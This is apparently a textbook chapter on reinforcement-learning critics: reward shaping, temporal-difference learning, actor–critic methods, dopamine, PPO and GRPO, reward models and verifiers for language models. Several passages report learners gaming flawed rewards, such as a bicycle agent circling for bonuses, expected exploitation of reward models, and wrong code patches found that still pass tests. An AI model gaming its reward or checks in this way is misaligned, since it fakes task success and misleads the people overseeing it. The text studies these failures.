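Adding rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping, and the obvious approach is to reward progress. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* describes a program that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When it received a bonus for moving toward the goal, it learned to ride in circles, because it got the bonus on part of every lap and no penalty for moving away on the rest.

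Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, show how to avoid this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives each state a number for how promising it looks. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let the agent visit states $S_0, S_1, \ldots, S_T$ and add up the discounted extra rewards:

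$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(S_T) - \Phi(S_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel, as the scores of unfinished histories did earlier, this time even with discounting. If the episode ends at step $T$, we set the potential of the final state to 0. If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^T\,\Phi(S_T)$ shrinks toward 0. Either way, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(S_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

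Take a bicycle that starts 3 steps from the goal. Let the potential be 3 minus the distance, so that it is 0 at the start, 1 at two steps away and 2 at one step away. The rider approaches to within one step, then circles back to the start. With $\gamma = 0.9$, one lap gives:

| Move (distance to goal) | Naive bonus: +1 for getting closer | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
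| 2 to 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Discounted total | 1.9 | 0 |

Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the ride. With the naive bonus, riding straight there earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52, and circling forever earns $1.9/(1 - 0.9^4)$, or about 5.52, so the rider should circle. With the potential-based reward, riding straight there earns 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.81 × (1 − 2) = 0.81, the same as with no shaping, and circling earns 0.

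The same correction fixes the chess rewards for promising positions. Their discounted total was about 0.772, although the discounted reward for winning was 0.729. If we use the scores 0, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 as potentials, set the final potential to 0 and add the reward of 1 for winning, the four rewards become 0.18, −0.29, 0.46 and 0.6, and their discounted total is 0.729.

Ng and colleagues also prove that if an extra reward for moving between states doesn't have this form, there are environments in which adding it makes a worse policy earn the most reward. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to use another kind of bonus without changing which policy is best.

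Potential-based shaping turns out to be the same thing as giving the learner a good first guess. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves this for several algorithms, and for Q-learning the reason is short. Let one learner use shaping and start with estimates $Q(s,a) = 0$. Let another receive no shaping but start with $Q'(s,a) = \Phi(s)$. As long as $Q' = Q + \Phi$, the error that drives the unshaped learner's update is

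$$r + \gamma \max_b Q'(s',b) - Q'(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is the shaped learner's error. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount after the same experience, and the difference between their estimates stays equal to $\Phi$.

The effect of a first guess fades as the agent learns, which also limits what shaping can do. Singh and colleagues point out that the bird, which couldn't see the worm, needed a lasting change in its behaviour, because the best policy it could compute from the designer's goal left it stuck. Shaping would only have helped it reach that policy sooner. So a designer must choose between guidance that is safe but temporary and guidance that can make up for a permanent weakness but may lead the agent astray.

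### How people write rewards

Most designers don't seem to make this choice deliberately. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox reports on a review of 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to autonomous driving. Thirteen used shaping, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. He and his colleagues examined eight of these closely, and none kept the shaping separate from the task reward or used a recognized method of making shaping safe.

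Knox's main test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Any sensible person would prefer the parked car. But if a reward function gives +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash, a car that completes four stretches and then crashes earns +3, while the parked car earns 0. Nine of the published reward functions could be tested this way, and seven of them gave the crash the higher return.

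This doesn't mean that the seven functions would produce cars that crash on purpose, since a drive that arrives safely normally earns even more. The ranking matters when the agent can't be sure of arriving safely. One published function for crossing an intersection gives +1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. If we ignore the small cost per step and the chance of a collision is $q$, an attempt is worth

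$$(1 - q) - 10q = 1 - 11q$$

on average. This is better than staying parked whenever $q$ is below 1/11, so the function endorses a driver who crashes once in every twelve crossings. A penalty of 10 looks severe next to a reward of 1, but it is far too small.

The discount can also make the reward differ from the standard. Driving programs often take ten steps per second. Knox calculates that at that rate, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward keeps only 10% of its value 23 seconds ahead and 1% at 46 seconds. A crash one minute away barely affects the return, although it would matter to any passenger.

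Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how people choose such numbers. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, which meant writing one, training an agent with it, and adjusting the numbers if they didn't like the result. Numbers chosen this way may suit only the algorithm the experts tested them with.

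To measure this, Booth and colleagues returned to the hungry-thirsty world and tested 5,196 reward functions under different discounts, learning rates and algorithms. The best function for one setup was often not the best for another. Knox puts the agreement between rankings from different setups at less than 0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

They then asked 30 experts to choose a reward function and an algorithm for a smaller version of this world. By the researchers' measure, 68% overfitted, meaning they picked a reward that worked with their own setup but did worse than an alternative across other setups. One expert tried a function that scored 138,092 with one algorithm, then chose another that scored only 1,031 with the same algorithm.

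More seriously, 53% of the experts wrote reward functions whose best policy didn't do the task. Most of the experts (83%) had ranked the situations from best to worst and given each a number in that order. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Because the agent maximizes the sum of these numbers over time, numbers that look sensible one at a time can still favor a policy that doesn't do the task.

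Suppose the food is 15 steps from the water, and the agent is lucky enough not to get thirsty for 20 steps. Walking to the food earns 15 × 0.3 = 4.5, eating for 5 steps earns 5, and walking back hungry and thirsty earns −15, for a total of −5.5. Staying at the water and drinking for those 35 steps would have earned 10.5. Under this reward, the agent should never go to eat, even though eating is the only thing the task counts. In their own large experiment, Booth and colleagues excluded functions that rate being only hungry at least as highly as being only thirsty, because such functions can't express the task.

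We can't infer from thirty people and one small grid how often professional designers make this mistake, and a real project has more time for testing. But the grid needed only four numbers, and real reward functions often have more terms, each with effects that are harder to see.

Knox recommends first writing a task reward that contains no guidance, and keeping any shaping in a separate function. The designer can then plot both returns during training and notice if the shaped return rises while the task return doesn't. Singh and colleagues could measure how much the thirst penalty helped only because they had likewise kept the fitness function separate.

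### Letting a program find the reward

If people are bad at choosing the numbers, a program can search for them. Singh and colleagues did this by testing nearly every combination on a coarse scale. AutoRL is a broader approach, which Booth and colleagues trace back to 2010. It uses a program to learn the reward function along with other design choices, sometimes by a process modelled on evolution.

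Booth and colleagues point out that AutoRL methods typically find a good reward function, fix it, and then tune everything else, such as the structure of the neural network. But a reward that was best for the original learner may not be best for the tuned one, so they suggest searching for the reward and the other settings together. This follows directly from defining an optimal reward for a particular agent. The bird's reward transferred well from the dark room to the fan because the learner stayed the same when the world changed.

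An automatic search also needs a way to score the candidate reward functions, even if a language model proposed them as code instead of the search choosing from a fixed set of numbers. In the hungry-thirsty world, one line of code can score them by counting the steps without hunger, but nobody can write a similar line to check whether an answer is helpful or a shirt is well folded.

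## How does feedback reach the moves made long before the reward?

A chess program that receives −1 for losing has to work out which of its moves caused the loss. It can penalize them all, as Widrow's blackjack learner did, and let the luck average out over many games. It will usually learn faster if something grades each move separately, but the standard grades only the result of the game.

Dietterich and Buchanan's report on critics describes LEX, a program that used search to get from a standard for whole solutions to a standard for single steps. Tom Mitchell and colleagues developed LEX, which learned to solve integrals. It started with the legal operations, such as integration by parts, but had no information about when each one was useful. By its standard, a good solution reached the answer efficiently.

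Take $\int 3x\cos x\,dx$. Integration by parts splits the expression into two factors, one to differentiate and one to integrate. Differentiating $3x$ gives

$$3x\sin x - \int 3\sin x\,dx$$

which is nearly finished. Differentiating $\cos x$ gives

$$\tfrac{3}{2}x^2\cos x + \int \tfrac{3}{2}x^2\sin x\,dx$$

which is harder than the original problem. Both steps are legal, and nothing in the rules of calculus favours either.

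Once LEX had solved a problem, its critic took the most efficient path it had found and marked every step on it as a good example. It marked steps that led off the path as bad examples, sometimes after having the problem solver explore an abandoned branch further. The learning element then generalized from the marked steps to rules, such as differentiating the $x$ when it multiplies a sine or cosine.

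These grades could be wrong, because the most efficient path found isn't always the most efficient path there is. LEX also needed a finished solution before it could grade anything, and it had to go back and try the other branch. A program can do this with an integral, but it can't go back and try another move while a pole is falling. A value critic does the same conversion without going back, by learning from experience to estimate how things will turn out.

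### Values and temporal differences

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on. Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, define it for a given policy $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

If a program can compute this number, or a good estimate $V$ of it, just by looking at the current state, it has a forecast of the long-term consequences as soon as it gets there. It can then grade a single step by how much the forecast changed. The grade is the temporal-difference error, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one:

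$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

Suppose a chess program plays the last three moves of a game it loses, with no discounting. The value after the game is 0 because no more reward can follow.

| Move | Estimate before | Reward | Estimate after | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.5 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Third | −0.4 | −1 | 0 | −0.6 |

The second move gets the most blame, although the penalty arrived one move later. The errors add up to −1.1, which is the final reward of −1 minus the first estimate of 0.1. The estimates in between cancel in the sum, so they affect only how the total is divided among the moves.

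Inaccurate value estimates can divide the total error badly among the moves. Suppose the first move was the blunder, and the correct value after it was −0.3, not 0.6. The errors would then be −0.4, −0.1 and −0.6, which also add up to −1.1. With the wrong estimate, the program reinforces the blunder and penalizes the next move for the damage.

The part of the error that comes from the estimates, $\gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$, has the same form as the potential-based shaping reward, except that the potential is learned rather than chosen by a designer. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, calls this part secondary reinforcement and the reward itself primary reinforcement.

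### Learning an estimate from another estimate

The value critic uses the same error to correct itself. After each step, it moves its old estimate a little toward the reward plus the new estimate:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \eta\,\delta_t$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. This looks circular, since the new estimate may be as wrong as the old one. Barto's answer is that the target also contains a reward the agent has actually received, so it is "more like the blind being led by the slightly less blind." Under fairly general conditions, the estimates converge to the correct values for a fixed policy.

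As an example, the table gives the error at each step on four successful attempts at a task with three steps, A, B and C, and a reward of 1 after C. All estimates start at 0, $\eta$ is 0.5, and there is no discounting.

| Attempt | Error at A | Error at B | Error at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

On the first attempt, only C gets credit. C then has a positive value, so on the second attempt reaching it from B counts as an improvement, and B gets credit. A gets its first credit on the third attempt. With more attempts, all three estimates approach 1 and their errors approach 0.

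A program could instead wait for the end and train every estimate on the actual return, but one return includes all the luck of one game. Suppose a chess program reaches a new position that leads to a familiar one, from which it has lost nine games in ten, and then happens to win. The actual return is +1, but the familiar position's value, 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8, is much better evidence of what the new position is worth. Sutton, who named temporal-difference methods, argued in 1988 that they converge faster and predict better than conventional methods. Barto, Sutton and Watkins report his result that a target combining real rewards with a later estimate often works better than the return itself. The program can also compromise by collecting real rewards for several steps and estimating only what comes after.

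Temporal-difference learning can predict things other than reward. Barto, Sutton and Watkins suggest using it in speech recognition to anticipate which word a speaker is in the middle of saying. The learned predictor is a value critic only when the signal it predicts comes from a critic that scores events as good or bad.

### The actor–critic algorithm

A policy can learn from these errors as well. In the version Barto describes, the actor keeps a preference for each action in each situation, and each step of the task goes as follows:

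1. The actor chooses an action, usually the one with the strongest preference.
2. The environment moves to a new state, and the critic assigns a reward.
3. The value critic computes the temporal-difference error.
4. The value critic changes its estimate for the old state in proportion to the error.
5. The actor changes its preference for the action it took in proportion to the same error, and leaves its other preferences alone.

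A positive error means that things went better than expected, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. If things went as expected, nothing changes, even when the reward was large. The actor can learn to act for the long run using only the error for its latest action, because that error already takes expected future reward into account.

Barto's diagram shows two critics inside one box. The fixed critic assigns the primary reinforcement that evolution has wired in, and the adaptive critic, or value critic, predicts that reinforcement.

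### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's 1959 checkers program is the earliest temporal-difference learner that Barto, Sutton and Watkins know of. Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal recount in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection* that Samuel found it easy to credit the rules that combined to produce a triple jump, but much harder to find the earlier rules that had made the jump possible. His program compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to change the evaluation of the earlier one.

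Sutton and Barto's textbook points out that the design was weak because the program received no reward for winning. The program could have settled on giving every position the same value, which would have made every difference between evaluations zero and stopped the learning. Samuel tied the evaluations to the game by fixing the weight on having more pieces than the opponent. Extra pieces usually help a player win, but a program could in principle make its evaluations very consistent without getting better at winning.

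### The pole balancer

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) bases its estimates on a reward, the failure signal in its pole-balancing task. *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars* (Politis and Licata, 1983) gives the equations, in which the reward is −1 on failure and 0 at all other times.

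The state is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto's *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, which used the same learning scheme, divided the possible combinations into 162 regions. Fifty times a second, the controller checked which region the state was in and pushed the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. It had to push every time, so the pole never stayed upright by itself.

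Each region had one weight in the actor and one in the value critic. The actor added random noise to its weight and pushed right if the result was positive or zero, and left if it was negative. The value critic's weight was its estimate for the region. Suppose the pole tips from a region with an estimate of −0.2 into one with an estimate of −0.7. If we ignore the small effect of the discount, the error is −0.5, and the actor gets a penalty well before the pole falls. If the next push brings the pole back, the error is +0.5. The learner therefore receives positive feedback for a recovery, even though the task's reward is never above zero.

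The controller also kept a fading record, called an eligibility trace, of which regions it had recently visited and which way it had pushed there. An error changed the weights of all these regions, and changed the most recent one most. If the record shrinks by a tenth each step, a push made ten steps ago still gets about 35% as much credit or blame as the latest one.

Rosen and colleagues report that the 1983 controller balanced the pole for over 60,000 steps, or 20 minutes at fifty steps a second, before the end of its hundredth trial. They also ran the actor ten times with the value critic and ten times without it. After 100 trials, the actor lasted an average of 131,297 steps with the critic and 1,578 without it.

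The comparison doesn't entirely favour the value critic, though. Rosen and colleagues also tested an actor with no value critic, which got a bonus for returning to a region it had visited earlier in the trial, and a larger bonus for returning sooner. It averaged 400,736 steps. This bonus suits pole balancing very well, because returning to a region means that the controller hasn't failed. But it would have rewarded the bicycle, which was supposed to reach a goal, for riding in circles. Rosen and colleagues suggest punishing recurrence in tasks of that type. With a value critic, the designer doesn't have to decide whether to reward or punish recurrence, because the critic learns from the failures which regions are dangerous.

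Other groups also got the controller to work. Politis and Licata found an error in the original program, and after they fixed it, the pole fell too fast for their controller to learn. They lengthened the pole from 0.25 to 10 metres, which makes it fall more slowly, and in one typical run the controller passed 10,000 steps on its 28th trial. These poles were all simulated, but Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, tried the controller on a physical pole, and it also improved as it learned.

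### A fixed standard and changing estimates

The value critic's estimates depend on the policy as well as on the world. Suppose a chess position contains a winning sacrifice that must be followed by six difficult moves. The position might be worth 0.9 for a program that finds all six, but −0.5 for one that usually goes wrong on the third. Both estimates can be correct, and both rest on the same reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. When the weaker program improves, its old estimate becomes wrong even though nothing about chess has changed. This happens constantly in an actor–critic method, because the actor keeps changing the policy that the value critic evaluates.

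Estimates that have become wrong can still be useful. Selfridge and colleagues trained their controller to balance a light pole, which took 68 failures on average, and then made the pole ten times heavier. The controller failed 20 more times before it succeeded again, while one that started with the heavy pole failed 86 times. Earlier training helped more when the track was shortened from 4.8 metres to 2. A controller that started on the short track failed more than 250 times, but one that trained first on tracks of 4.8, 4 and 3 metres failed 82 times in total, including on the short track.

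They also changed the standard by adding a penalty, a tenth as large as the one for failing, for every step on which the pole was within one degree of vertical. That is the natural place to balance a pole, but the controller cut its time there from 22% to 8%. With a larger penalty, it spent even less time there and failed more often. The value critic could only learn how much the new penalty would reduce future reward, and had no effect on whether upright counted as good.

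LeCun (2022), a set of lecture slides, makes the same separation a design principle. The agent has an "intrinsic cost" that nothing can change and a trainable cost that predicts the intrinsic cost's future values. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a broken behavioural rule, and the agent's ultimate goal is to keep it low over the long run. LeCun calls only the trainable cost the "critic".

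LeCun's agent would plan by imagining the results of its actions in a learned model of the world. It can only plan so far ahead, and the trainable cost can then estimate the costs that come later. For example, a robot that looks ten seconds ahead would predict no damage from a plan that leaves it at the top of a staircase with one wheel over the edge. The plan's intrinsic cost is 0 for all ten seconds, so only a prediction of later cost can count against it. LeCun's proposal is an architecture rather than an experimental result, so it gives no evidence about how well the two costs would work together in a complete agent.

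### Dopamine and prediction error

In 1995, Barto noticed that an adaptive critic's errors resemble the activity of dopamine neurons that Wolfram Schultz had recorded in monkeys. He suggested that these neurons, like the temporal-difference error, might both correct predictions and adjust actions. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) established the idea. At first, dopamine neurons fired when a monkey received unexpected juice. After the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their activity dropped at the time it was due.

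The formula gives the same pattern. Let the juice be worth 1, without discounting, and assume that the monkey can't predict when the light will come on:

| Event | Reward | Next value | Current value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Light, after learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected juice is missing | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

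On this account, dopamine neurons signal the difference between what happened and what the animal had predicted, not the reward itself. Expected juice still has a reward of 1, although the neurons barely respond to it. The difference they signal depends on a critic somewhere else that assigns juice its reward.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale Reinforcement Learning in the Brain*, found that different dopamine neurons in mice discount the future at different rates. The brain may therefore keep many value estimates where the textbook algorithm keeps one, which would let it distinguish rewards that a single estimate cannot. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 0.9 now and a reward of 1 one step later both have a value of 0.9, but with $\gamma = 0.5$ their values are 0.9 and 0.5.

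That result extends the theory, but Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal that doesn't fit it. In *Dopaminergic Action Prediction Errors Serve as a Value-Free Teaching Signal*, they trained mice to choose a side according to a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, followed how unexpected the animal's action was in that situation, not how much reward it led to. Such a signal strengthens whatever the animal often does in response to a sound. It could help build a habit, but something else has to make sure the habit is good.

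*Duration Between Rewards Controls the Rate of Behavioral and Dopaminergic Learning* (Burke and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct challenge, which concerns the speed of learning. The experiments varied the time between rewards for mice learning to connect a cue with a reward. The amount the mice learned from each pairing increased in proportion to the time between pairings. Over a fixed period, removing up to 19 of every 20 pairings did not reduce what the mice learned.

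The standard update predicts much less learning from fewer pairings. With a learning rate of 0.1, twenty pairings raise an estimate from 0 to about 0.88, while one raises it only to 0.1. A defender of the theory can let the learning rate grow in proportion to the time between pairings, but the temporal-difference formula doesn't explain why it should. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which the animal looks back from each reward to find its causes. Many dopamine neurons still show the 1997 pattern, but it has become harder to argue that one prediction error, with one learning rule, accounts for everything dopamine does.

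### Language models without a value critic

The credit problem is extreme for a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The state is the question plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). An answer may run to thousands of tokens, and the reward often arrives only after the last one.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a common training method called PPO. A value critic estimates the expected reward at each token, and PPO combines the critic's temporal-difference errors into an "advantage," which is how much better or worse than expected an action turned out. The update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. To keep one batch of answers from changing the model too much, PPO removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond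 a set multiple of its old value, such as 1.2.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) dropped the value critic in *DeepSeekMath*. Their method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, keeps PPO's limit on the size of each change. It has the model answer the same question several times and grades each answer against its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

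GRPO gives up the ability to grade each step of an answer separately. Suppose one of the wrong answers starts with a good idea and then makes an arithmetic mistake. A value critic might estimate the chance of success at 0.25 before the answer, 0.7 after the good idea and 0.1 after the mistake. The errors are then +0.45, −0.6 and −0.1, which add up to −0.25. GRPO's grade, before it divides by the standard deviation, is also 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, because the group's mean also estimates the question's value. But GRPO applies that grade to both the good idea and the mistake, so it has to rely on other samples, in which the same idea leads to a correct answer, to balance this out.

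Sutton and Barto wouldn't count the group mean as a value critic. *Being Actor-Critic*, a set of lecture slides, quotes their rule that a method is actor–critic only if it uses its estimates to update other estimates. An average that the method only subtracts is a baseline. The distinction matters because a wrong estimate of the next state can bias the learner in a way that a baseline doesn't.

Shao and colleagues had two practical reasons for the change. The value critic in PPO is usually another network about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train the critic to be accurate at every token when only the last token has a reward. The alternative is unusually easy with language models because a program can return to the same question any number of times, as LEX could return to an integral, whereas a robot can't retry a grip once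 it has dropped the plate.

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which all the rewards are equal. If all four answers are wrong, each is average and every advantage is 0. A value critic's prediction of 0.25 would still make all four advantages negative. *DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) discards groups with equal rewards and samples more questions until the batch contains only groups with mixed results.

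Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is about 2.65, but if four are correct, each gets 1. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, and they leave the division out.

### Does the value critic still help?

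Comparisons of the two approaches have had mixed results. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) found that simple methods without a value critic outperformed PPO at training language models on human preferences. They argue that a pretrained model is such a good starting point that it doesn't need many of the techniques PPO uses to keep learning stable.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2024) found that PPO's value critic was barely better than chance at picking the best of several possible next steps in mathematical reasoning. They instead estimated the value of a partial answer by having the model finish it several times and averaging the results. For example, if the model succeeds in 6 of 9 attempts from that point, the estimate is about 0.67. This beat ordinary PPO, so grading single steps did help once the grades were accurate. The method takes extra computation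 and, like LEX, depends on being able to return to an earlier point.

Other researchers tried to repair the value critic. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) traced its failures on long answers partly to poor starting estimates and partly to the way PPO blends errors over many steps. A common setting shrinks the influence of later errors by 5% per token, so less than 1% of the signal is left after 100 tokens, and answers may be thousands of tokens long. They trained the critic before the policy began to learn and removed this shrinkage from the critic's training.

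Yue and colleagues (2025) made further changes in *VAPO* and tested it on a 2024 mathematics competition against other methods using the same 32-billion-parameter base model. VAPO scored about 60, compared with 50 for DAPO, which has no value critic. Ordinary PPO scored 5, and VAPO without the early training of its value critic scored 11. A poor value critic was much worse than none, but a well-trained one was apparently better. VAPO also borrowed improvements from DAPO and added others unrelated to value estimates, so its ten-point lead can't be credited to the value critic alone.

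## What acts as the critic when nobody can write the reward function?

The critic receives a written answer as a list of tokens and a photograph of a folded shirt as a grid of pixel values. No known formula can compute from these whether the answer is helpful or the shirt is well folded, although people can often judge both at a glance.

Even a reward for winning a game can take some work to define. Mathewson points out that the rule sets for the board game Go give different winners in rare cases, so designers had to adopt one with a computable score.

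A person could grade every step, but a learner may need thousands of hours of experience, so designers look for a way to grade it that takes less human time.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a network called a reward model to predict what a person would prefer, and used its output as the reward. The person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. They could also say that the clips were equal or that they couldn't compare them. The reward model gave each step a number, and a clip's score was the sum of these numbers.

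To connect scores with choices, they used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If clips A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that the person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that the person picks A is 82%. Training adjusts the network to assign higher probability to the choices people made. The loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice, so it is 0.20 if they pick A and 1.70 if they pick B. A surprising choice changes the scores much more than an expected one. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

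This is the same choice model as in the example of the pedestrians and the horn, with $\beta$ fixed at 1, so the reward model also assumes that people mostly choose what they value. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this type of learning, warns that a wrong assumption about how people err can lead to poor conclusions about what they prefer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 82% only to 79%, but it matters when the scores are far apart. With a gap of 10, the formula without this allowance gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so one careless click would badly distort the scores. With the allowance, that chance never falls below 5%.

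The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every step in two equally long clips wouldn't change the network's predictions. Comparisons of such clips therefore contain no information about this constant, even though a constant like it determined whether the agent in the maze left or stayed until its time ran out. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to average zero. They also changed the simulated robot tasks to remove cues that gave the goal away, such as the episode ending when the robot fell over.

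Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. They judged less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to reward with a formula. On some tasks the agent did better than one trained on the true reward, possibly because people gave credit for progress that the true reward didn't count.

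Ouyang and colleagues (2022) applied the method to text in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. People ranked several answers to the same request. The reward model took the request and one whole answer and produced a single number. The raters agreed about 73% of the time, which makes it hard to say how accurate a reward model should be, since no model can match both raters when they disagree.

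The formula represents disagreement among raters as a small gap between scores. If 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. But a policy trained to get the highest score will write short answers every time, not 60% of the time, unless something else in its training prevents this.

Developers usually test a reward model on answers whose ranking is already known. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2025), the model must pick the best of four answers, and models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first *RewardBench*, which used pairs. A high score doesn't guarantee a good critic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, describes a study in which a critic that worked through a checklist was less accurate on *RewardBench* than specialized reward models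 but trained better policies.

The raters' judgment is the only standard here. If they don't look up a false date in an answer and prefer that answer, the comparison trains the reward model to score similar answers higher.

### Pass or fail

For some tasks, a program can check the result. In mathematics, the model is told to put its final answer in a box. A verifier extracts the answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with an answer key. The reward is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. For code, the verifier runs the program on a set of tests and reads the log. Usually every test has to pass, so a program that fails one of twelve tests gets 0, the same as a program that doesn't start.

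This type of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and DeepSeek made it popular with *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. DeepSeek took a language model that had only learned to predict text and used GRPO to train it on problems with checkable answers. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning in the required place. This training included no worked solutions, but the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models at this stage because it expected the learner to exploit them.

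R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and switched between languages, but neither problem affected its reward. For the later R1 model, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, and used reward models to score its answers to general questions for helpfulness and harmlessness.

A pass-or-fail reward also doesn't depend on how the model got its answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method, and a verifier would still give it a reward of 1.

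Verifiers also make plain mistakes, and answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of all correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58%. The cause is often a trivial difference in notation, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Four settings of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, which were all mathematically identical to the key. One setting accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

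Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs, because a handful of tests can't cover everything a program might do wrong. When researchers expanded the tests of one popular coding benchmark 80-fold, the measured success rates fell by as much as 19 to 29%. In another study, an attacker program was allowed repeated attempts to find a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. It succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

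Even a correct formal proof may not solve the intended problem. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, can certify that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses that problem.

### Language models as judges

Most requests have no answer key or test suite. For these, a designer can give the question and the answer to a language model and ask it to judge the answer. The judge replies with yes or no, a score out of ten, or a choice between two answers, and a few lines of code turn the reply into a reward. The standard comes partly from the judge's instructions and partly from what it has learned about how people evaluate writing.

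*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That level of agreement is encouraging for matters of taste, but two judges can agree and both be wrong, so researchers also test judges on questions with known answers.

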